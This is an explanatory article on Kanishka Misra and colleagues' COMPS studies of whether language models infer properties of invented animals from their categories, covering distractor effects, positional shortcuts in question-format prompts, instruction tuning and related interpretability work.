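# Kanishka Misra and colleagues on how prompts change property inference in language models

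## What is property inheritance, and why did language models seem to lack it?

Psychologists use the term "property inheritance" for inferring that a thing has a property because the category it belongs to has it. For example, suppose someone reads, "A wug is a beaver. A dax is a gorilla." The names are made up, so the reader knows only what kind of animal each one is. A reader who also knows that beavers have flat tails and gorillas have no tails can still conclude that a wug has a flat tail and a dax does not.

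Language models, the programs behind chatbots, predict text word by word. In the early 2020s they did badly on this problem, as Misra, Rayz and Ettinger found in *COMPS* (2022), which shares its name with a dataset and came out at a conference in 2023. *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models* (2024), a follow-up by Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald, found that models did much better when the prompt included worked examples and instructions. But when the problem was phrased as a question, many models answered based on a word's position rather than its meaning.

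Kanishka Misra, the first author of both papers, is an assistant professor of linguistics at the University of Texas at Austin who studies language, concepts and generalization. According to TTIC, a computer science institute in Chicago where he worked before, he tests AI models with ideas from research on human concepts, and also uses the models as simulated learners to generate hypotheses about how people acquire language. The COMPS work is research of the first kind.

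### Why the animals are invented

Someone who is told that Luna is a cat will assume that Luna can meow and has a tail, even if they have never met her. Researchers have studied this kind of inference, called property inheritance, since at least the 1960s. It is appealing as a theory of memory because a person can store "has a tail" once, with "cat", instead of storing it again for every cat.

People more readily extend a category's properties to members that resemble the category, and *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (2024) reports that language models' judgments also track similarity strongly. The rule that every member has every property of its kind is therefore an idealization, but it is still reasonable to expect a model to follow it in the beaver case, where nothing about the wug suggests an exception.

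An invented word makes the test harder to pass by memorization. A model's training text may include "beavers have flat tails" many times, but it is unlikely to include anything about the tails of wugs. If the model links the wug to a flat tail, that link should depend on the word "beaver".

### How to score a model that is not asked anything

In the original COMPS format the model does not answer a question. The researchers read its probabilities directly. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next, and multiplying these along a phrase gives the probability of the phrase. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

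log p(has hooves | context) = log p(has | context) + log p(hooves | context, has)

Log-probabilities are never above zero, and a score closer to zero means a more likely phrase. Some older models, such as BERT, fill gaps using the words on both sides rather than writing from left to right. These models need a substitute score, calculated by hiding each word in turn and adding up the log-probabilities of the hidden words.

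One such score is close to useless on its own. "Has a flat tail" is a rarer phrase than "is big", so it will probably score worse after almost any animal, whether or not it is true. The remedy is to use a minimal pair, which is two test items that differ in one respect. A competent model should prefer a particular one of the two, meaning only that it gives that item the higher probability.

The method comes from the study of grammar, and *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) explains why it works there. Hu and colleagues argue that a sentence's probability depends both on how likely people are to want to convey its message and on whether it is grammatical. "He went to the store" is more probable than "Cordelia went to the store" only because its message is more common, since both sentences are grammatical. If two sentences carry nearly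 the same message, the difference in their probabilities is evidence about grammar. They tested this account on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. They also confirmed its prediction that raw probability poorly separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones when the sentences aren't matched in pairs.

COMPS applies the idea to facts instead of grammar. It keeps the property phrase fixed and changes the words before it, comparing log p(can bark | A dog) with log p(can bark | A cat). Only "can bark" is scored, so it does not matter which animal has the more common name. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the true version scores higher, and random guessing would give 50%.

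Hu and colleagues point out that asking a model directly tends to understate its abilities, because a question such as "Is this sentence grammatical?" also tests whether the model can interpret the word "grammatical". Fill-in-the-blank tests can mark correct answers wrong, because a prompt such as "Ravens can ___" has many right answers and the tester may not have thought of the one the model gives.

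### Three steps, each closing off a shortcut

Misra and colleagues started from a list of properties that 123 people had produced for everyday things. Such lists are incomplete because people leave out obvious properties. For example, they had listed "can breathe" for only 6 of the 152 animals. Misra and colleagues used an extended version of the list, with gaps filled by hand, which contained 521 concepts and 3,645 properties. They built 49,280 pairs from these.

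The first step tests models on real things. A model should assign a higher probability to "A robin can fly" than to "A penguin can ...". Even a model with only a vague idea of animals could tell a lion from tea when the property is being a mammal, so the dataset includes wrong answers that resemble the right one. For "has striped patterns", the right answer is a zebra, and the wrong answers are a horse (close in the taxonomy of concepts), a deer (many shared properties), a giraffe (a word that appears in similar text) and a bat (chosen at random). The resemblance made the task much harder. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and the best performer on similar wrong answers, scored at most 76% on any kind of them, while the weakest model in the study scored 71% on random ones.

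The second step uses only animals and introduces one novel concept. It compares "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly" with the same text using "penguin" instead of "robin". The phrase "a robin can fly" never occurs, so the model cannot succeed just by having memorized it.

A model can still succeed by association. "Robin" appears in one version and "penguin" in the other, so a model could pass because "robin" makes "fly" more probable, without using the statement that a wug is a robin. The third step therefore adds a distractor, a second novel concept tied to the animal that lacks the property. In the beaver example, both versions mention the beaver and the gorilla, and they differ only in whether the flat tail goes to the wug or the dax. To get this right for the right reason, a model has to keep track of which invented word goes with which animal.

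Misra and colleagues tested 22 models, ranging from 11 million parameters to GPT-J's 6 billion. The models averaged 67.1% accuracy on real animals and 68.9% with one novel concept. But average accuracy fell to 59.2% when a distractor came before the sentence about the right animal, and to 47.2% when it came between that sentence and the conclusion, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

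The property "has hooves" shows the decline. The right animal is a horse and the wrong one is a dog. The scores are GPT-J's log-probabilities for "has hooves", as Misra and colleagues report them.

| Text before "has hooves" | Right word | Score | Wrong word | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A … | horse | −3.829 | dog | −4.963 |
| A fep is a … . Therefore, a fep | horse | −2.153 | dog | −3.392 |
| A wug is a dog. A fep is a horse. Therefore, a … | fep | −2.919 | wug | −2.895 |
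| A fep is a horse. A wug is a dog. Therefore, a … | fep | −3.616 | wug | −3.092 |

GPT-J passes the first two rows comfortably. It narrowly fails the third, and it fails the fourth, where the dog comes last, by a clear margin.

### The pull of the most recent word

That last row is typical of what Misra and colleagues call a proximity effect. Models that write from left to right tended to attach the property to whichever novel concept the text had introduced most recently. A model that always did this would score 100% with the distractor first and 0% with the distractor in between, so detecting this pattern requires testing both orders. None of the models was that extreme, but GPT-J fell to 26.2 points below chance on the in-between items. That score covers only items where GPT-J had correctly identified which animal had the property, yet it still gave the property to the wrong invented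 word about three times in four.

A score that far below 50% is more informative than one at 50%, because it requires a consistent wrong rule rather than guessing. The effect grew worse with model size in the two left-to-right families that the authors tested in full, GPT-2 and the EleutherAI models, which include GPT-J. Distractors also lowered the scores of the gap-filling models, but the distractor's position had no regular effect, probably because these models read in both directions.

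GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger model of 2020, was too expensive to run on every pair, so the authors tested its four versions on a sample of 1,200 pairs from each subset. All four, including the largest at 175 billion parameters, did very well with a single novel concept but fell below chance on the in-between items. Among these versions, accuracy on those items did not decline steadily with size, and the largest did better than the second largest. Later OpenAI models with extra training on code or on human demonstrations were not clearly better.

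The encouraging result from the second step is also weaker than it looks. Models averaged 68.9% with a wug and 67.1% without one, so they sometimes got the inheritance item right after getting the underlying fact wrong. Such a model attributes "can fly" to the wug that is a robin, yet rates "a penguin can fly" above "a robin can fly". Misra and colleagues call these successes spurious. A model that inherited properties faithfully would fail every item whose underlying fact it had backwards, but the models passed 41.3% of these items with one novel concept, 55.6% with the distractor first and 42.8% with the distractor in between. Misra and colleagues take this as a sign of shortcuts. Rates this close to half would also fit noise, but either way these passes are not evidence of inheritance. Excluding them did not change the overall pattern.

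The nonsense words themselves might have affected the results. "Wug" comes from a famous 1958 study of how children learn English word forms, appears on Wikipedia, and is usually drawn as a bird. Misra and colleagues therefore repeated the test with random strings such as "kifosa" and "lepuvu". The models made the same choice 80% of the time on average, and GPT-J still showed the proximity effect. Changing "is a" to "is a type of" made even less difference.

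All these results describe models released by early 2023 and don't show what the systems of late 2026 can do. The dataset, COMPS, is still used to test small models. It was part of the official evaluation for the BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest in training language models on roughly as much text as a child might encounter. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, set the limits for this year's main tracks at 100 million and 10 million words. COMPS is hard for models trained on so little text. The four 100-million-word models that Meyer (2026) compared in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* scored between 53% and 58%. Another entrant, Bylinina (2026), in *Augustinian BabyLM*, initialized a small model with word representations derived from pictures. This added about 1.4 points on plain facts and 3.7 with one novel concept, but almost nothing when there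 was a distractor.

### Was it a fair test?

In a 2022 paper on language models and nested grammatical structures, Andrew Lampinen objected to this style of testing. Researchers who study people explain the task and show some examples before testing them. The models got no explanation and were tested "zero-shot", meaning with no solved examples in the prompt.

A language model learns to imitate text by many people with different beliefs and habits, and a bare prompt gives little indication of whose text it should continue. Two sentences about wugs and daxes could begin a logic exercise, in which the third sentence follows from them, or a page of nonsense, in which it may not. If the model spreads its probability over both, its score understates how well it could do if the prompt made clear that this was a logic exercise. Lampinen wanted models to be "guided into an experiment-appropriate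 behavioral context", as people are.

People do not always need the guidance. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) gave online workers a single test item, with no practice or feedback, on the different task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Even when an irrelevant sentence replaced the instruction, most people did the intended task, seemingly by default. But they were paid a bonus for each correct answer, so they at least knew they were being tested. Nobody tested people on the COMPS items, and Misra and colleagues say they do not know whether people would resist the distractors. Their standard, that a model that has a fact should be able to use it, does not depend on human performance.

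Misra and colleagues accepted Lampinen's criticism as valid and conceded that examples might overcome models' susceptibility to distractors. They had two reservations. First, most of the evidence that models benefit from examples came from models far larger than the ones they had mainly tested. Second, a model could learn the wrong thing from the examples. If the animal with the property came first in every solved item, a model could learn either to reason from the category to the property or to choose the first animal named, and its answers to further items in the same order would not show which it had learned. A version of COMPS with examples would therefore need controls that the version without examples did not. Misra and colleagues left those controls for future work, and Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald built them in 2024.

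## How did the 2024 study tell inference apart from guessing by position?

If the first animal named is the right answer in every solved example, always picking the first animal fits the examples as well as real inference does. This worry had led Misra and colleagues to call for extra controls.

Telling the two rules apart requires a question to which they give different answers, such as one about a flat tail that names the gorilla first and the beaver second. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) had already built a test on this idea in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, which studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Such a model might label the second sentence as following whenever its words appear in a row in the first. This shortcut fails on "The judge near the baker slept", which contains the words "the baker slept" although it was the judge who slept. McCoy and colleagues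 collected many sentences on which shortcuts of this kind fail, and models trained on a standard dataset did very poorly on them.

Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, applied the idea to examples in a prompt. Their models had to turn statements into yes/no questions. In the examples, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always worked, and so did moving the main clause's auxiliary. The test included "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks", where "haven't" is the right word to move but "have" comes first. A model that relies only on position scores 100% on items like the examples and 0% on items like the zebra sentence. Mueller and colleagues found that having models write out intermediate steps tended to raise the first score but not the second, so without items like the zebra sentence, the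 method would have looked like progress.

### Two orders for the examples, two for the test

Misra and colleagues built their 2024 study the same way, but ran it in both directions. In the version they call FIRST-CORRECT, the first novel concept has the property in every example:

*A wug is a beaver. A dax is a gorilla. Therefore, a wug has a flat tail.*

In the RECENT-CORRECT version, the animals trade places and the most recent novel concept has the property:

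*A wug is a gorilla. A dax is a beaver. Therefore, a dax has a flat tail.*

The two sets of examples use the same animals, property and invented words. Each set is followed by a test item whose order either agrees with the examples or contradicts them. A model that has learned to infer should do well on both kinds of item, while one that has learned to guess by position should do well only when the order agrees.

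Running both directions matters because a model may favor a position before it sees any examples. The proximity effect in the earlier COMPS results was a bias of this kind, toward the most recent word. If the study had used only RECENT-CORRECT examples, it could not have shown whether a model that kept choosing the recent word had learned to do so from the examples or had been doing it all along.

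Mixing the two orders within one prompt would have broken the tie between the rules, but Misra and colleagues describe no such condition. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested tie-breaking examples on other tasks in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. In one of their ambiguous prompts, all the positive reviews were about movies and all the negative ones about restaurants, so a model could sort by sentiment or by topic. Tie-breaking examples raised two GPT-3 models' use of the intended feature by 9 to 21 points on average. But when the intended feature was less obvious, such as text length, the instruction-tuned model still followed it only about half the time.

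### The same problem as a statement and as a question

The study poses each problem in two formats. Let S stand for the two statements "A gek is a beaver. A wif is a gorilla." The original format, COMPS, counts a model as correct when

log p(has a flat tail | S Therefore, a gek) > log p(has a flat tail | S Therefore, a wif)

The new format, COMPS-QA, puts the property into a question and counts a model as correct when

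log p(gek | S Question: Which one of them has a flat tail? Answer:) > log p(wif | S Question: Which one of them has a flat tail? Answer:)

COMPS scores the same words after different texts, while COMPS-QA keeps the preceding text fixed and varies the words being scored.

That swap brings back a problem that COMPS avoids. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Surface Form Competition* that a model can give a correct answer a low probability just because the wording is rare. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada", but it ranked "Canada" above "U.S. of A." COMPS-QA compares two different words, and a model might give "gek" a higher probability than "wif" for reasons unrelated to beavers. Misra and colleagues therefore counterbalanced the names, so that a model that always chose the same one would score 50%.

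Misra and colleagues expected COMPS-QA to encourage answers based on position, because the possible answers are the two novel concepts and a model can choose one by always naming the first. In COMPS, the name is already in the text and the model has to predict a property.

Some arithmetic makes the difference clearer, although Misra and colleagues do not put it this way. Imagine a reader with one consistent set of probabilities about who has what. For that reader, Bayes' rule gives

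log [p(gek | tail) / p(wif | tail)] = log [p(tail | gek) / p(tail | wif)] + log [p(gek) / p(wif)]

The left side corresponds to the COMPS-QA score. The first term on the right corresponds to the COMPS score, and the second is the reader's preference between the names before hearing about the tail, including any habit of choosing the most recent name. If knowledge about the animals favors "gek" by 1 and position favors "wif" by 1.5, the reader passes the COMPS item but fails the COMPS-QA item with the same knowledge.

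This is only an illustration, since a language model need not be consistent across two differently worded prompts. Position can also affect results in COMPS, since the proximity effect appeared in that format.

### Keeping other shortcuts out

A model could also succeed by copying. If the prompt included an example in which the beaver was the one with the flat tail, a test item about beavers would partly test whether the model could look things up in the prompt. Misra and colleagues therefore set aside 50 of the dataset's 152 animals, with their properties, for the examples and drew the test items from the rest. They also used different invented words in the examples and the tests. The examples used twelve, such as "wug" and "dax", which was enough for a new pair in each of six examples, and the tests used only "gek" and "wif".

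The choice of examples could make a model look good or bad, so Misra and colleagues made 10 sets of 6 examples. They used the same 256 test pairs with every set.

Misra and colleagues wrote four instruction templates, each in a COMPS and a COMPS-QA version, and also ran every test with no instruction. The shortest template is a single sentence that describes statements introducing novel entities as types of real animals, then asks for a true statement or an answer. Two longer templates open with the importance of reasoning about the properties of things and then describe the format in detail. The most inventive one, "aliens", tells the model that aliens have come to Earth with their own language for talking about our animals, and that its job is to help them learn about those animals. This explains the strange words, which is close to what Lampinen had asked for when he objected to testing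 models without context. None of the templates includes an instruction to ignore the order of the names.

The study covers eight pretrained models, meaning models trained only to predict text:

- GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters
- OPT-6.7b
- Llama-2 at 7 billion and at 13 billion parameters
- Mistral-7B
- OLMo-7B
- Llama-3-8B
- Gemma-2-9B

The study also covers instruction-tuned versions of the last four, so models can be compared before and after that extra training. To fit the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 onto one graphics card, the authors reduced its weights to 4 bits each, so its scores may differ a little from those of the full model.

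All this adds up to 2,420 runs per model. Misra and colleagues give only the total, but it follows from the design:

2 formats × 5 instruction settings × 2 test versions × (1 + 6 × 10 × 2) = 2,420

The 1 in the brackets is the run without examples. The rest is the runs with one to six examples, drawn from 10 sets, in 2 orders. With 256 pairs per run, each model made about 620,000 comparisons.

### What different kinds of model would score

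The table gives the accuracy, in percent, that some imaginary models would have on items that agree with the order in the examples and on items that contradict it. The last two columns pool the FIRST-CORRECT and RECENT-CORRECT results.

| Model | FIRST-CORRECT: agree | FIRST-CORRECT: contradict | RECENT-CORRECT: agree | RECENT-CORRECT: contradict | Pooled: agree | Pooled: contradict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
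| Infers from the animal | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Guesses | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Copies the position in the examples | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Always picks the first name | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

Three of these four models average 50%, so the average alone doesn't distinguish a model that guesses from one that follows a rigid rule. The gap between scores on agreeing and contradicting items identifies the copier. The model that always picks the first name still looks like a guesser in the pooled columns, because its successes under FIRST-CORRECT cancel its failures under RECENT-CORRECT.

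The paper's main charts pool the two versions in this way, and the appendix separates them. The distinction mattered because one of the instruction-tuned models did lean toward whichever name came first.

The same problem arises with real models, which usually mix inference with other strategies. A model that infers correctly on 60% of items and guesses on the rest scores 80% on both kinds of item. A model that infers correctly on 60% and copies the position in the examples on the rest scores 100% when the order agrees and 60% when it doesn't, which also averages 80%. If the second model instead chose the first name on the rest, its pooled scores would be 80% and 80%, the same as the first model's. A pooled chart without a gap is therefore weaker evidence against positional answers than it appears.

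The 100% in the top row applies only to a model with correct facts about the animals. A model that attributes flat tails to gorillas will get the gek and the wif backwards even if its reasoning is perfect. Misra and colleagues therefore measured base property knowledge by comparing the probability of the property after each animal's name, such as "has a flat tail" after "beaver" and after "gorilla". They did this for every test item, with no examples, and used the result as a reference line for the other scores. The original COMPS study reported accuracy separately for the items whose underlying fact a model had right, but the 2024 study did not. A model could therefore reach the line by passing different items from the ones whose facts it had right.

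### How precise are the scores?

The design has two weaknesses that Misra and colleagues do not discuss. One is the size of the test set. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual formula for the standard error of an accuracy score p on n independent items, √(p(1 − p)/n). With p at 0.5 and n at 256, the standard error is about 3 percentage points. A 95% interval around a score of 50% runs from roughly 44% to 56%, so a single run at 54% does not show that a model is doing better than chance.

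The paper's error bars do not capture this, because they show how much scores vary between sets of examples. The study used the same 256 pairs with every set. If those pairs happen to be easy, averaging over the ten sets will not correct for that.

The true uncertainty may also be larger than 3 points. The formula treats the items as independent, but the tests draw on only about 100 animals, so many pairs must share one. Miller shows that related items can make the standard error much larger, and in one reading test it more than tripled. The formula also fails near 0% and 100%, where a model that copies positions would score, because its error shrinks to zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which for 256 correct answers out of 256 runs from 98.5% to 100%. A gap of 40 points between agreeing and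 contradicting items is too large for these problems to explain, but differences of a few points between models deserve little weight.

The other weakness is how Misra and colleagues chose which instructions to report. For each model they show the template with the best average performance, but the condition without instructions has only one version, so the comparison favors the instructed condition. Part of the advantage is real, since some templates probably do work better than others, but part may be luck. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that choosing a prompt and reporting its performance on the same data biases the result upward, and recommends using separate data for each step. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in tuning experiments on a large question-answering test that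 the winner's score can overstate performance enough to change which setup looks best.

If four templates were equally good and each score had an independent error of 3 points, the highest score would be roughly 3 points too high on average. The real figure is probably lower, because the templates share test items, so luck on those items affects all four alike. The reported scores are still better evidence that some instruction can help than that a typical one does.

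Choosing the template with the highest average does not make a model look more prone to shortcuts, because a model that still answers by position does so even with the most successful of the four instructions.

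## How far did examples, instructions and instruction tuning help?

Examples helped a great deal when the problem was a statement, but much less reliably when it was a question. With no examples in the prompt, the eight pretrained models scored at chance on average in both formats. In the statement format, called COMPS, Misra and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily as they added examples, until the models did about as well with invented animals as with real ones. Examples could do little more than this, because solved problems about other animals will not correct a model that attributes flat tails to gorillas.

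The examples shared no animals or invented words with the test items, so the models could not have copied the answers. Position does not explain most of the gain either, because accuracy generally rose even on items whose order contradicted the examples. Lampinen was therefore right to object that testing these models without examples had understated what they could do.

Llama-2-13b and OLMo-7B were exceptions, as they sometimes followed the positional heuristic on COMPS when the prompt had no instruction. Misra and colleagues describe this as occasional and still conclude that a few examples can bring out genuine property inheritance in this format.

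### Instructions did little without examples

Given instructions but no examples, every pretrained model performed at chance. This is a little surprising, because the longer templates explicitly describe the task, which should have helped a model that had only mistaken a logic exercise for nonsense. Misra and colleagues conclude that the improvement depends on how instructions and examples interact. They reported only the template with the best average performance for each model, so one of the other three might have done better without examples.

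A chance score could come from guessing or from always favoring one position, and the earlier COMPS results suggested that models favor the most recent name. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, argue that models guess on a similar problem. Their prompts used invented names in chains of two facts, for example that species A is part of genus B and that B is part of family C, and the model had to name A's family. Llama-2-7B could do this with one chain, but adding a second, irrelevant chain halved the probability of the right answer and made the wrong family about equally likely.

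But Guo and colleagues put the chains in random order and averaged over many prompts, so a model that always favored the last chain would produce the same averages. Their fine-tuning result is more informative. After training on only 1,000 prompts with one irrelevant chain each, Llama-2-7B usually answered correctly even with four irrelevant chains. Misra and colleagues changed only the prompts, not the models' weights, so the gains on COMPS must come from abilities the models already had.

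### Many models failed when the problem was a question

In COMPS-QA, examples led many of the pretrained models to choose by position. The clearest cases were GPT-2 XL, OPT-6.7b, Llama-2-7b and OLMo-7B, which did much better when the order of the test item agreed with the examples than when it contradicted them.

Models sometimes scored below chance on the items that contradicted the examples. Many therefore averaged about 50% overall, even though they were not simply guessing. They had picked up the wrong rule from a handful of examples and applied it to new names and new animals.

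A lack of knowledge about animals doesn't explain this well, because the same models roughly matched their base property knowledge in the statement format. As the Bayes' rule illustration suggests, a preference for one of the names affects the results in COMPS-QA but cancels out in COMPS. If the examples make a model favor the first name strongly enough, that preference can outweigh its knowledge about beavers without erasing it.

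Misra and colleagues predicted that models would rely on position more in COMPS-QA. They count about 11 of 16 cases as fitting the prediction, and in 9 of them the position heuristic badly hurt performance. The 16 cases appear to be the eight pretrained models, each with and without instructions. They do not say how large a gap had to be to count, so these numbers roughly summarize the charts.

Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B sometimes leaned toward the position in the examples, but their overall accuracy was consistently above chance and close to their base property knowledge.

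Size does not explain which models failed. Llama-2-7b and OLMo-7B failed but Mistral-7B did not, though all three have about 7 billion parameters. More training text was not sufficient either. Llama-2-7b was trained on 2 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many as OPT-6.7b, but it also failed. The models also differ in data, design and training methods, so comparing eight of them cannot isolate the cause.

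### What instruction tuning changed

Misra and colleagues also tested instruction-tuned versions of OLMo-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with instructions in the prompt. All four scored above chance in both formats, although several started near chance and rose above it only with examples. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy was nearly the same regardless of the number of examples, which suggests that the instruction alone was enough.

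These results favor instruction tuning, but less strongly than "four out of four" suggests. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B were already above chance on COMPS-QA before instruction tuning, so their success afterwards is weak evidence of what it added. OLMo-7B is the better test because its pretrained version clearly failed. The instruction-tuned version did better overall, but it had a positional problem of its own.

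OLMo-7B-Instruct preferred whichever novel concept came first. When the first concept was the right answer in every example, the model did better on questions where the first was right again, which copying the examples could explain. But it also did better on those questions when the second concept was right in every example.

OLMo-7B-Instruct's preference for the first option differs from the failure of the pretrained OLMo-7B, which tended to follow whatever order the examples had. It is also the opposite of the proximity effect in the earlier COMPS study, where models favored the most recent name. Misra and colleagues do not know what in the tuning produced it and leave the question to future work. Testers who always put the right answer in the same position would misjudge OLMo-7B-Instruct, overrating it if the answer came first and underrating it if the answer came second.

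### The conclusion became narrower

In the first version of the study, from January 2024, Misra and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL, OPT-6.7b, the two Llama-2 models and Mistral-7B, and their conclusion was critical of language models in general. They published the final version in November 2024 at EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing. It covered twelve models, and they concluded that *many* models trained only to predict the next word were still prone to shortcuts. They named Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B as exceptions and described the instruction-tuned models as substantially more robust.

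The narrower conclusion fits the evidence better, since two of the pretrained models did well even when the problem was phrased as a question. But the published abstract ends with the broad claim that the principles of this kind of inference are "yet to be mastered by LMs", so readers of the abstract alone will miss the exceptions. The share of models that failed also depends on which ones the study included. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, and a study with more models of that age would probably have found more failures.

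Misra and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single dataset and that their results may not apply to other tests of meaning. Extending the study would take considerable work, because other tests use different definitions of meaning and many have no well-defined shortcut to compare with the right answer. They also note that all the problems were in English and that accuracy scores show little about how a model computed its answer.

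### How might a model find the right name?

Later research on simpler problems offers some clues about that computation. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how models answer questions such as "Who loves pie?" after reading "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie." They found that models combine three methods:

- **Position:** the model finds that "pie" is in the second pair and retrieves the name from the second pair.
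- **Word:** the model uses the word in the question to retrieve the word paired with it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this the lexical mechanism.
- **Direct pointer:** the model retrieves a pointer that leads straight to the answer. They call this the reflexive mechanism.

To separate the methods, they ran a model on two texts and copied part of its internal state from one run into the other. For example, the original text might be "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" and the other "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They copied the state from the end of the other text, just before the model retrieves an answer, into the run on the original text, so that the new answer would show what the state contained.

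| Information in the copied state | Answer to the original question |
|---|---|
| Look in the second pair | jam |
| Look for the word paired with "Ann" | ale |
| Follow the pointer to "pie" | pie |
| Nothing that affects retrieval | tea |

They did this with nine instruction-tuned models of 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of twenty pairs, position dominated at the beginning and end but became unreliable in the middle, where the other two methods took over. Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarized the pattern with a formula for the score that a model gives to the candidate answer in pair *i*:

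score(i) = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

i_P, i_L and i_R are the pairs indicated by the position, the word and the pointer, and the *w* terms are weights fitted to the model's behavior. Square brackets equal 1 if the condition inside them is true and 0 otherwise. N is a bell curve centered on i_P, so position also gives some support to neighboring pairs. The curve's width, σ, is greatest in the middle of the list. For one 2-billion-parameter model, this formula matched the model's output probabilities with a similarity of about 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula that used only the exact position scored 0.44, slightly worse than assuming every answer was equally likely.

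Each COMPS item has only two pairs, one at the beginning and one at the end, and earlier studies found that position explains retrieval well in lists of two or three. A model may therefore use position on COMPS even when it answers correctly. Given "A gek is a beaver. A wif is a gorilla" and asked which has a flat tail, it could connect the tail to the beaver, find the beaver in the first pair and answer "gek". If the animals trade places, it would find the beaver in the second pair and answer "wif", which is also correct.

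That is very different from answering by position alone. A model that has learned "choose the first name" outputs "gek" in both cases, regardless of the animals. Both models have an internal signal for "first" or "second", determined by the beaver in one and by the solved examples in the other. The COMPS-QA failures may occur because examples in a consistent order override the signal that should come from the animal. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not test this on COMPS, and their models were all instruction-tuned, whereas the four clearest failures were pretrained models without that tuning.

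Their work suggests another reason why the question format might be harder. A model that reads from left to right processes "gek" before "beaver", so its state at "gek" cannot yet contain information about the beaver. COMPS gives the model the name and requires it to find the animal, which comes later in the pair, so it can look the animal up by word. COMPS-QA gives it the animal and requires it to find the name. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that looking up by word cannot work in this direction, which leaves position and the direct pointer. This explanation is also untested on COMPS, but it would make position errors more likely in the question format, where Misra and colleagues found them.

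*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that CodeLlama-13B gathers the relevant facts once it knows what it has to answer, instead of keeping a full record as it reads. The researchers gave models descriptions of objects in boxes, followed by instructions to move the objects. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the contents of the boxes from a model's internal state. Just before CodeLlama-13B answered, the probes could tell whether an object was in the box in question with nearly 90% accuracy, against about 50% for guessing. Probes for where each object was, across all the boxes, stayed below 30%, against about 12% for guessing. If models also gather facts this way on COMPS, changing the question could change which facts they gather, even if the statements about the gek and the wif stay the same.

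Position also helps to predict when models make errors in longer lists. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) compares two predictors of error across seven models: a pair's position in the list and the overlap between the model's internal representations of the items. Position alone distinguished errors from correct answers with a score of 0.59 to 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the overlap improved the score by less than 0.005. But a pair's position did not predict which wrong answer a model would give, so the errors do not seem to come from always choosing the same place in the list.

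A model may also still encode which items go together when it answers wrongly. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, gave 16 models lists of eight pairs, then some random text, then a question about one pair. They trained probes to read the correct pairing from a model's internal state and tested them on questions the model had answered wrongly. Across the 14 models with enough errors to measure, the probes beat the 12.5% accuracy of random guessing among the eight candidates by about 20 percentage points on average. They did best on OPT-1.3B, a smaller relative of OPT-6.7b, recovering the right answer to 65% of the questions it had missed.

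Ravulapalli and colleagues then pushed the model's internal state toward the answer the probe had found. Accuracy rose in all eight models tested, by about 17 points on average, though some correct answers became wrong. The pairing was therefore often present in a usable form when the model answered incorrectly. OPT-6.7b may similarly have kept the gek paired with the beaver while answering by position, but the prompts in *Legible Failures* contained no solved examples that could have taught a model to favor one position.

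## What does this mean for testing larger instruction-tuned models?

The 2024 study is weak evidence about the systems people use in late 2026. Its largest model had 13 billion parameters, and Misra and colleagues did not have any of the models write out their reasoning. Many current chatbots reason in writing before they answer. A model that has written "a gek is a beaver, and beavers have flat tails" has already done the hard part of a COMPS item, since it only has to conclude that a gek has a flat tail.

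There seem to be no published results on the COMPS distractor items or COMPS-QA for large models released in 2025 or 2026. Researchers still use COMPS, but mostly on small models. *Baby Scale* (2026) applies it to models trained on individual children's language input, and *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) lists it among the tests for models that learn from limited text. Current large models may do well on these items, and the lack of results is no reason to think they would fail. For people testing these models, the 2024 study is more useful as a guide to how such a test can mislead.

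### Probabilities or written answers

Many companies do not release their models' probabilities, so Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, had to leave many advanced models out of part of their analysis. Without probabilities, testers cannot run the original COMPS format and have to ask questions and read the answers. In that question format, many of the 2024 models answered by position.

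Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy argued in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) that the two measures are not interchangeable. In *XCOMPS* (2025), He, Nie and colleagues draw on that work to distinguish performance (whether a model gives correct answers) from competence (what it has represented internally). In their view, asking a model questions mainly measures performance.

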